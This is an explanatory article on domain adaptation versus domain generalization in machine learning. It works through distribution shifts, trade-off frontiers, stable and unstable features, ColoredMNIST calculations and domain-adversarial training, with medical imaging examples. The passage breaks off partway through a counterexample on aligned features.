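# Adapting a model to one target domain versus keeping it robust to unseen domains

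## Domains, adaptation and robustness: the basic ideas

A machine learning model is trained on data from particular sources, such as certain hospitals, customers, cameras or years. When people use it on data from other sources, its accuracy often drops. Engineers broadly respond in one of two ways. *Domain adaptation* means collecting data from the new source and adjusting the model to it. *Domain generalization* means training a model from the outset to cope with sources that nobody has sampled yet. The two aims share many methods and sometimes help each other, but a model that fits one source better can also do worse on others.

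In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems: the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They scored each neural network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A neural network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

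Much of that 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals and had little to do with the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and a network could identify an image's hospital almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the combined test. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the joint network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

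Zech and colleagues then varied the clue by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate but different splits of the cases between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so the confidence intervals of the two scores there overlap and the size of the loss is uncertain. A loss is what one would expect if the network had learned to recognize hospitals.

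### Domains and risk

A *domain* is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, written $P_d(x,y)$ for domain $d$. Each hospital above is a domain, with X-rays as inputs and diagnoses as labels. The *risk* of a model $f$ in a domain is its average loss there:

$$R_d(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate and accuracy is one minus the risk.

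A *source domain* is one whose data the model learned from before any adaptation. The *target domain* is the one developers are adapting it to. An *unseen domain* contributed no data, labelled or unlabelled, to training or adaptation. This condition is easy to break by accident. Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the best, and if they pick the version that scores best in the "unseen" domain, they have used data from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call this oracle selection and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark.

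*In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new samples from the distribution that the model trained on, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on samples from a different one. Which samples count as ID therefore depends on the model's training data. Images from an Indiana hospital are OOD for a model trained on images from New York, but they become ID once the model is fine-tuned on that hospital's images.

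The gap between the two can be large. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, report a tumour classifier for tissue slides that scored 93.2% in the hospitals it trained on and 70.3% in another. But part of such a gap may arise because the new domain is harder. For example, individual wheat heads are more difficult to detect where the crop grows densely, whatever the model trained on. To separate the effect of the shift from this difficulty, they recommend holding the test domain fixed and changing the training data. On their wheat images, a detector that had some training data from the test regions scored 63.3% there, and a detector without any scored 49.6%. Because both were tested on the same regions, the difference of almost 14 points is due to the shift rather than to harder images.

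The opposite error is possible too. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports an X-ray model whose AUC, averaged over ten findings, rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 on an outside collection, probably because the outside labels were cleaner. Conclusions about robustness also depend on the measure. On another collection, the same model still ranked patients well by likelihood of edema, with an AUC above 0.82, but the cut-off score tuned at NIH caught only 0.8% of edema cases, down from 42.4%. The model would have been useless for edema in a clinic that relied on its yes-or-no answers.

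### How domains differ

The joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)P(y\mid x) = P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation of label to input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. If a clinic starts to see older patients, its X-rays will change, but any given X-ray will still warrant the same diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common causes of this shift. In principle, a single rule can serve both domains. For changes of population, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add that the training data must cover the kinds of case that occur in the new domain, and the model must be flexible enough to fit the true relation. They put changes of scanner in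 a separate category because a new scanner changes the image but not the anatomy. If the new images are too blurred to show a small lesion, $P(y\mid x)$ has also changed.

Under *label shift*, the frequency of each label changes, but what examples with each label look like, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic makes a disease more common without changing what it looks like, but the change in frequency affects what a doctor should conclude from an image. Suppose a certain shadow appears in the images of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients. If 34% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about an 80% chance of having it. If 1% have pneumonia, the chance is about 7%.

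Under *concept shift*, the relation $P(y\mid x)$ changes. For example, two hospitals may use different grading scales, so one records "moderate" for an image the other would record as "severe". Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without further assumptions about the change, and suggest that relabeling part of the data may be necessary.

The type of shift matters because correcting for one can make another worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that rescaling a model's output probabilities often corrects for a change in disease frequency, but may badly distort those probabilities if the real cause is a new scanner. It is also not obvious from the outputs which shift has occurred. With 250 mammography exams, a test that used only the model's outputs detected 25% of the scanner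 changes, whereas tests on image features detected at least 80%, provided the feature extractor had had some training.

### What data each setting has

Adaptation and generalization differ in what the developer may look at. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), a study that treats oil wells at different sites as domains, separates the cases by the target data available during training. With fully labelled data and adaptation during use added, the list looks like this:

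| Setting | Data from the target domain | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised domain adaptation | Labelled | Local radiologists label several hundred of their own X-rays |
| Semi-supervised domain adaptation | Unlabelled, plus a few labelled | They label twenty and hand over the rest as they are |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Unlabelled only | The hospital shares its archive without diagnoses |
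| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs that arrive during use | The model adjusts itself as patients come in |
| Domain generalization | None | Nobody knows yet which hospital will buy the model |

In the last row, the developer has data only from the source domains, usually several, and has to assume that some regularity they share will also hold in the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that the methods differ mainly in which regularity they rely on.

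The same model can fall under two rows at different moments. *Back to Source* (2026) describes a test-time method for models that keep adapting as one domain follows another. Its evaluation includes the first batch of images from each new domain, before the method has made any update there. On that batch the adapted model's features already lay closer to those of the source data than an unadapted model's did, so what it had picked up in earlier domains carried over. (The measure was the match between feature statistics, which is weaker evidence than accuracy.)

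### Three meanings of "worse elsewhere"

People often say that an adapted model is "worse elsewhere", which can mean three things. The model may have become less accurate in a source domain it used to handle, which is called *forgetting*. It may have become less accurate in an unseen domain. Or it may have improved in the unseen domain, but by less than in the target domain. The invented figures below show one model's accuracy before adaptation and for four possible results of adapting it to hospital B.

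| Model | Hospital A (source) | Hospital B (target) | Hospital C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Forgets only | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Fails in the unseen domain only | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Gains less in the unseen domain only | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| None of these | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The fourth row causes the most confusion. Showing that adaptation hurt accuracy in a domain requires a score from that domain before adaptation. Somebody who tests only the finished model finds 85% in B and 75% in C and may conclude that adaptation lowered accuracy in C by ten points, when it raised it by five. The pneumonia network's 0.815 in Indiana also looks poor beside 0.931, but networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, so adding a second hospital seems to have helped.

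Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found that fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals steadily worsened predictions for academic hospitals. Fine-tuning does not always cause such forgetting. *Comparing the performance of a deep learning-based lung gross tumour volume segmentation* describes a Dutch model for outlining lung tumours. Its developers fine-tuned it on fewer than 100 Indian patients, stopping slightly early to limit forgetting. The model improved on new Indian patients, and its performance on Dutch patients did not change significantly.

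Fine-tuning can also be used to improve robustness. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) aimed to make models for tissue slides insensitive to which scanner had produced a slide. After fine-tuning, slides from five centres left out of the fine-tuning data no longer clustered by centre, and eight of the ten models also ranked better on a general set of pathology tasks.

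Adapting a model to a target domain can make it worse on that domain. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), developers moved a hospital's ultrasound model to a cheap handheld probe, and fine-tuning it on very few local images made its measurements on that probe less accurate. Each doubling of the local data cut the error by about 0.75 mm, but the fine-tuned model never beat the original with the amount of data available to the study. An average over the target domain can also hide losses on some classes. In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, a model built for one endoscopy site found more cases in three classes than a model brought in from another site, but fewer in two, and those two losses were clinically important.

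### Fine-tuning, linear probing and the trade-off frontier

Most current models start with *pretraining* on a large and varied body of data, then learn a narrower task. Such a model can be split into a feature extractor $g_B$ with parameters $B$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a last linear layer or "head" $v$, which turns those numbers into a prediction, so the model is $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$. *Linear probing* trains only $v$ and keeps the pretrained features fixed. *Fine-tuning* continues training on the new data, and full fine-tuning updates both $v$ and $B$.

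Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image datasets with a shift between training and test data. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. Based on these averages, a developer seems to have to choose between two more points of accuracy in the target domain and seven more outside it.

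Whether we must choose between target-domain accuracy and robustness depends on what other models are possible. The *trade-off frontier* is the set of models whose accuracy in the target domain cannot be raised without lowering it elsewhere. One model can be better in the target domain and another better elsewhere while both are well short of this frontier, as full fine-tuning and linear probing were here. Kumar and colleagues also tried linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, which beat full fine-tuning alone by about one point ID and ten points OOD. It also beat linear probing on both.

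An experiment can show that a model is off the frontier by producing a better one, but showing that a model is on the frontier requires an argument about the domains themselves, because someone may later find a better method. A measured conflict between a target domain and the rest may therefore be built into the problem or produced by the method. The seven points that fine-tuning lost on those ten datasets came from the method. When two hospitals grade the same image differently, the conflict is built into the problem, because a model that sees only the image and gives one answer has to disagree with at least one of them.

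## When one model cannot be best in every domain

The conflict between two hospitals that grade the same image differently is one case of a general argument, which has three premises:

1. In each domain $d$, the best prediction for an input $x$ depends on $P_d(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given that input.
2. $P_d(y\mid x)$ differs between domains by enough to change the best prediction for some inputs.
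3. The model sees only $x$, and $x$ does not reveal the domain.

If all three hold, no single model is best in every domain. A model has to give the same answer to such an input in every domain, and in some domain that answer will be wrong more often than necessary.

The dependence on $P_d(y\mid x)$ follows from the definition of error. A classifier that answers $k$ to input $x$ errs with probability $1-P_d(y=k\mid x)$, so the best answer is the most probable label:

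$$f_d^*(x)=\arg\max_k P_d(y=k\mid x)$$

Suppose a certain X-ray would be "severe" with probability 0.9 at hospital A and 0.2 at hospital B, and "moderate" otherwise. A model that answers "severe" is wrong 10% of the time at A and 80% at B. If it answers "moderate", it is wrong 90% of the time at A and 20% at B. Either answer gives one hospital an error rate on that image 60 or 80 percentage points higher than its own best model would.

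Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, turn this into a lower bound on the accuracy lost. They compare the best classifier that sees only $x$ with the best one that also receives information about the domain, such as its name. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest difference in probability between the most probable label and the runner-up, for any input in any domain. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that two domains, drawn at random for the same input, have different most probable labels. The classifier that sees only $x$ then has an average error rate at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$ higher than the other. The factor of one half arises because a single prediction can match the most probable label in at most one of two domains where those labels differ. With $\gamma=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the error rate is at least six percentage points higher, whatever the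 training method.

Dissimilar inputs alone do not create the conflict. Photographs and pencil sketches of dogs look very different, yet one classifier can label both. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, using three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). It averaged 98.6% accuracy on the style they had left out. *Complementary Domain Adaptation and Generalization for Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning* (Cho, Park and Kim, 2023) describes the conflict more loosely, as occurring when the target domain is vastly dissimilar from all others.

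### Where the relation between input and label changes

Whether $P(y\mid x)$ differs between domains depends largely on where the labels come from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two cases. People label photographs by looking at the image, and they do this in much the same way everywhere, so $P(y\mid x)$ is often stable. When the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the label does not come from the image, and $P(y\mid x)$ may well change.

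Label shift alone can change the best prediction for a given input. In the earlier pneumonia example, the best yes-or-no answer for the same shadow is "yes" where the disease is common and "no" where it is rare, even though the disease looks identical in both places.

Missing variables have the same effect. Two people of the same age, education and occupation may earn very different amounts in two states, and a table without a column for local wages doesn't show why. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies 7,650 pairs of source and target places in three datasets about people. It describes research on this kind of shift as limited, because changes in the inputs dominate in vision and language.

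Some language tasks are an exception, since readers disagree about what a sentence expresses. Zhu and colleagues used 59,235 sentences that 1,481 people had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, and treated each person as a domain. A language model correctly predicted 49.1% of the test ratings when given only the sentence, and 90.5% when also given the rater's demographic profile. That gain is surprisingly large for facts like age and region of upbringing, and the profiles may have come close to identifying individual raters. Information about the person helped much less on Amazon reviews by people absent from the training data, where giving the model twenty other reviews by the same person raised its accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%.

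If $P(y\mid x)$ is the same everywhere, the conflict disappears, provided that the model is flexible enough and has enough data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a precise version. They assume that the true relation is among the rules the model can express, and fit the model to source data alone by choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, its excess loss in the target domain is then at most

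$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of source examples, and the matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much information an average source or target example carries about the parameters. In the worst case, no other method beats this by more than a constant factor.

For a straight line through the origin with constant noise, the trace is the average of $x^2$ in the target domain divided by its average in the source domain. If target inputs are three times as spread out, the developer needs nine times as many source examples to reach the same loss. The shift increases the data needed but does not force a choice between domains, because the same line is best in both. The guarantee holds only if the source data carry some information about every parameter.

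### When the input reveals the domain

A conflict in $P(y\mid x)$ also disappears if some function $g$ recovers the domain from the input. The single predictor $f(x)=f^*_{g(x)}(x)$ is then the best one in every domain, because it applies each domain's rule to that domain's inputs.

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, give the example of magnetic resonance images from different brands of scanner. The edge of an image might reveal the brand while the diagnosis depends on the centre. Telling the model the brand would then add nothing. In general, they show, knowing the domain $D$ can only help if

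$$I(Y;D\mid X)>0$$

which means that the domain carries information about the label beyond what the input already provides. This quantity is zero if $P(y\mid x)$ is shared, and also if the input reveals the domain, so it covers both ways out of the conflict. A positive value does not guarantee a conflict in accuracy, though. If a label has probability 0.6 in one domain and 0.9 in another, the domain is informative but the best answer is the same.

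A classifier can often identify where an input came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network identified which of three large image collections a picture came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers have since run the same kind of test on fifteen collections of brain scans, on licence plates and on text. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested pretrained models for tissue slides. Using features from one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier recognized the medical centre 99.3% of the time but the type of cancer only 83%.

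A model that can recognize the domain may still use that information badly. De Jong and colleagues also classified each tissue image by the images most similar to it. When this method gave the wrong cancer type using Phikon-v2, the most similar image of a wrong type came from the same centre as the classified image in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. The features held enough information to treat each centre separately, but these errors arose because the classifier matched images by centre instead of by disease.

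Recognizing the domain also helps little when the domain is unseen. The model may detect that an image comes from a new hospital, but it has no examples of how that hospital grades images.

### Stable and unstable features

The argument so far treats the input as a whole. In practice, one part of an input may relate to the label in the same way everywhere while another part does not. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines the difference formally. A feature $\phi(X)$ is *stable* if the label is independent of the domain once the feature is known:

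$$Y\perp D\mid \phi(X)$$

Equivalently, $P_d(y\mid\phi)$ is the same in every domain. The feature is *unstable* if $Y\not\perp D\mid\phi(X)$, so the same feature value corresponds to different label probabilities in different domains. Stable and unstable features are also commonly called "invariant" and "spurious".

Whether a feature is stable or unstable depends on the set of domains. A feature may be stable across the hospitals of one city but unstable across those of a whole country. A stable feature also isn't necessarily useful. For example, if each label is equally common in every domain, a feature that doesn't depend on the input is stable.

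Unstable features can be very informative. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network for assessing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show. The most accurate model for such photographs therefore has to use the ink, but there will be no ink where the model examines patients before a doctor does.

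An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much accuracy can be at stake. A feature $x_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label $y$ equals $x_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a second feature $x_2$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1. The value of $\sigma^2$ varies by domain. The best linear prediction from both features is

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_2$$

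At $\sigma^2=10$, the first rule puts about 91% of the weight on $x_2$ and has a mean squared error of 0.91. The stable rule $\hat y=x_1$ has a mean squared error of 10, eleven times as large. But if the instrument that measures $x_2$ breaks and is stuck at a million, the first rule's predictions will be off by roughly 900,000, while the stable rule's mean squared error will still be 10.

Unstable features force a trade-off only when the stable features leave some uncertainty about the label and the unstable ones reduce it. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a classifier that tells cows from camels by green or sandy backgrounds and then fails on cows at the beach. This failure is avoidable if the animal's shape is always sufficient to identify it, because adding the background then cannot improve a model that uses shape correctly, even in the pasture.

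### Coloured digits in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset, ColoredMNIST, in which both conditions hold and the best possible accuracies are easy to calculate. They gave images of the handwritten digits 0–4 the label 0 and images of 5–9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. Shape therefore predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. They then coloured the images, using red for label 1 and green for label 0, so that colour matched the final label with probability $p$. They set $p$ to 0.9 and 0.8 in the two training domains and to 0.1 in the test domain.

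Given the label, errors in shape and errors in colour are independent, so each image falls into one of four groups:

| Which clue gives the correct label | Share of images | At $p=0.9$ | At $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $0.75p$ | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Shape only | $0.75(1-p)$ | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Colour only | $0.25p$ | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Neither | $0.25(1-p)$ | 2.5% | 22.5% |

A model can see whether the two clues agree, but not whether they are correct. When they agree, it should accept their shared answer if $0.75p\geq0.25(1-p)$, that is, if $p\geq0.25$. When they disagree, it should follow shape if $0.75(1-p)\geq0.25p$, that is, if $p\leq0.75$. The best accuracy in a domain is the sum of the two larger shares:

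$$\max\{0.75p,\;0.25(1-p)\}+\max\{0.75(1-p),\;0.25p\}$$

When $p$ is above 0.75, this equals $0.75p+0.25p=p$. When $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, it equals $0.75p+0.75(1-p)=0.75$, and when $p$ is below 0.25, it equals $1-p$. The best accuracy is therefore $\max(0.75,\,p,\,1-p)$.

| Rule | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
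| Best rule for that domain | 90% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Points lost by using shape alone | 15 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

The accuracy of a model that follows colour falls from 90% to 10%. Using shape alone lowers accuracy by 15 points at $p=0.9$, but doesn't lower it for any $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75. Colour still carries information in most of that range. At $p=0.7$, shape is right 87.5% of the time when colour agrees with it and only 56% when it doesn't. Shape is more likely to be right than wrong in both cases, so adding colour improves the model's confidence estimates but not its accuracy.

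All the premises of the argument hold here. Take a red image of a 3, where shape suggests label 0 and colour suggests label 1. Label 1 has a probability of 75% at $p=0.9$ and under 4% at $p=0.1$, and nothing in the image reveals the domain. (A batch of images would, because the clues agree on 70% of images in one domain and 30% in the other, and some methods exploit this to use colour safely in a new domain.)

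The same table gives the trade-off frontier between these two domains. Suppose a model follows colour on a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of the images where the clues disagree, and follows shape on all other images. Its accuracy in percent is $75+15q$ at $p=0.9$ and $75-65q$ at $p=0.1$, so it loses 4.3 points at $p=0.1$ for each point it gains at $p=0.9$. No training method can improve on this rate as long as the model judges one image at a time. Adapting to $p=0.1$ creates the same problem in reverse. The best rule there is to answer the opposite of what colour suggests, which scores 90% at $p=0.1$ and 10% at $p=0.9$.

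Trained networks come fairly close to these figures. Arjovsky and colleagues found that a network trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The first number exceeds the 85% maximum for new images, presumably because the network memorized some training labels. A network trained on greyscale copies scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Their method, invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every training domain, reached 70.8% and 66.9%. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a network that learned from labelled images of the test domain reached 89.9% there, almost exactly the calculated optimum.

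The conflict in this example depends on the 25% of flipped labels, because without them shape would predict the label perfectly. If shape were right with probability $s$ instead of 0.75, the best accuracy would be $\max(s,p,1-p)$, and colour would improve on shape only for $p$ above $s$ or below $1-s$. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a pattern consistent with this. In clinical data with artificial spurious correlations, methods designed for generalization clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme.

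### Models that are too simple

A model may also have to trade accuracy in one domain for accuracy in another when $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in all of them, if the model is too simple to express it. Arjovsky and colleagues mention fitting a linear rule to $y=x^2$. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in domain A and between −1 and 0 in domain B. The best straight line for A is $\hat y=x-\tfrac16$, which has a mean squared error of 0.0056 in A and 1.34 in B. The best single line for both domains is the constant $\hat y=\tfrac13$, whose error in each is 0.089, sixteen times that of a line fitted to one domain. Adding a squared term lets one model fit both domains exactly.

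For models of this kind, Ge and colleagues show that fitting the unweighted source data is no longer the best choice. In some cases, the optimal method weights each source example by how common its input is in the target domain relative to the source domain. Those weights depend on the target, so each target has its own best model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that when no available rule does well in both domains, a method may return one that is wrong more than half the time, even if $P(y\mid x)$ is shared and the inputs of the two domains are hard to tell apart.

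Ge and colleagues argue that this cause matters less for modern networks, which have enough parameters to approximate almost any relation. It may still matter for small models, or when developers train only a small part of a large one.

### Too little data to choose between models

Large networks have the opposite problem, which is that many different parameter settings fit the target domain equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when this happens. Their simplest example is an epidemic in which each infected person initially infects $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, cases grow at rate $\beta-1/D$, and the early data determine only that difference. Both $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but by the model's equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak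 in the first case and under 5% in the second.

The same thing happens in image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on new photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on normal photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. They also trained ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease, and the copies' scores varied more on images from an unseen type of camera than on the standard test. The extra variation was larger than the camera test's small size (287 images) would explain.

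When identically trained models are equally accurate in the target domain but differ outside it, some of the accuracy lost elsewhere was avoidable, because another model reaches the same target accuracy while losing less. The better model is hard to find, however. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that accuracy in the training domain does not reliably indicate which model will do well outside it, and that developers have to use further knowledge about the task.

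Simplicity, as well as chance, affects which model training produces. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when many solutions fit the data, training tends to find the simplest, and unstable features are often simpler than stable ones. For example, a large green area is easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

### Telling the causes apart

Müller and colleagues suggest testing for a built-in conflict by comparing a model trained on the inputs alone with one trained on the inputs plus the domain's identity. On coloured digits, with equal numbers of images at $p=0.9$ and $p=0.1$, the best accuracy rises from 75% to 90% when the model is also given the domain.

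The test can give a false alarm if the model is too simple. A linear model of $y=x^2$ improves greatly when it is given the domain, even though $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in every domain. Repeating the comparison with a larger model helps to rule this out. When Zhu and colleagues added a written description of the image style to features from the DINOv2 image models, accuracy rose by 1.4 points with the small version and 0.2 with the large one, so most of the small model's gain was due to its limited capacity. With the newer DINOv3 models, the gain shrank less, from 1.6 points to 0.8.

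It can also miss a real conflict if there is too little data for the model to learn how the domains differ. Because it requires labelled data from every domain in the comparison, it cannot detect a conflict with a domain that nobody has sampled.

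## Domain-invariant features: what they protect and what they cost

Developers who cannot test a model in a new domain often train its internal features not to differ between the domains they have, in the hope that whatever those domains share will also hold elsewhere. These *domain-invariant* features can stop a model from relying on details such as which scanner produced an image or what is in its background. But they can also discard information the model needs, and in some cases they guarantee errors that an ordinary model would not make.

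### What has to stay the same

"Invariant" has at least three meanings in this literature. *Feature alignment* requires the features $\phi(X)$ to have the same distribution in every domain, regardless of the labels. *Class-wise alignment* requires the features of examples that share a label to have the same distribution in every domain. *Invariant prediction* requires a single classifier on top of the features to be the best in every domain. For common losses, this means the average label for a given feature value is the same in every domain, as it is for a stable feature.

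A feature can satisfy one of these conditions and fail the others. The table applies them to two features from earlier examples: the shadow on an X-ray, in hospitals where 34% and 1% of patients have pneumonia, and the colour of a digit in ColoredMNIST.

| Meaning | What must be equal | X-ray shadow | Digit colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment | $P_d(\phi)$ | No: 34% of images in one hospital, 11% in the other | Yes: half of the images are red in every domain |
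| Class-wise alignment | $P_d(\phi\mid y)$ | Yes: 80% of patients with pneumonia, 10% of others | No: the share of red images with label 1 varies |
| Invariant prediction | $P_d(y\mid\phi)$ | No: a shadow means an 80% or a 7% chance of pneumonia | No: red means label 1 with a probability that varies |

Colour meets the criterion for feature alignment even though it makes the model fail in the test domain, while the shadow does not meet it even though the disease looks the same in both hospitals.

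If label rates are the same in every domain, class-wise alignment implies the other two conditions. If label rates differ between domains and there are two classes, features can satisfy both feature alignment and class-wise alignment only if they carry no information about the label. This causes much of the trouble with invariant features.

### The bound behind feature alignment

The case for feature alignment rests on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate. It applies to unsupervised domain adaptation, where the target data have no labels. Apart from a term that shrinks as the samples grow, every classifier $f$ in a given class satisfies

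$$R_T(f)\;\le\;R_S(f)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+R^*$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the error rates in the source and target domains. Two classifiers from the class may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs. $R^*$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

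The proof takes three steps. Let $f^*$ be the classifier that achieves $R^*$.

1. In the target domain, $f$ errs at most as often as $f^*$ errs plus as often as the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the target domain at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ more often than in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, they disagree at most as often as $f$ errs plus as often as $f^*$ errs.

Adding these up gives the bound.

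A developer can measure $R_S(f)$ with source labels and estimate the distance between the domains without target labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a common shortcut for estimating this distance, which is to train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, the estimated distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. Developers can't measure $R^*$ without target labels, so methods based on the bound usually treat it as a small constant and reduce the other two terms.

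### Adversarial alignment

Ganin and colleagues turned this into a training method, the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN). It has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier, and both the label predictor and the domain classifier work on the extracted features. Let $L_y$ be the average loss of the label predictor on source examples, and $L_d$ the loss of the domain classifier on source and target examples. Training looks for a balance point of

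$$E=L_y-\lambda L_d$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much alignment counts relative to source accuracy. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a labelled source example and an unlabelled target example, and compute the features of both.
2. Update the label predictor to lower $L_y$.
3. Update the domain classifier to lower $L_d$, so that it gets better at telling the domains apart.
4. Update the feature extractor to lower $L_y$ and *raise* $L_d$, so that the features still predict the label but reveal less about the domain.

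The method is named for the opposing updates to the domain classifier and the feature extractor. Ganin and colleagues implement these updates with a *gradient reversal layer* between the two parts. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so standard training software can handle the whole network.

In a small demonstration, the source data were two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class. The target data were the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units fitted the source but misclassified part of the target, while a DANN of the same size classified every point correctly in both domains. The conditions were favourable because the two classes were equally common in both domains and the rotation was moderate. Ganin and colleagues also report gains over earlier methods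 on product reviews and photographs of objects.

### Aligned features with opposite labels

A classifier can predict every source label correctly from perfectly aligned features and still be wrong on every target example. Zhao and colleagues show this with a single input variable. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. Before alignment, the rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is always right in both domains.

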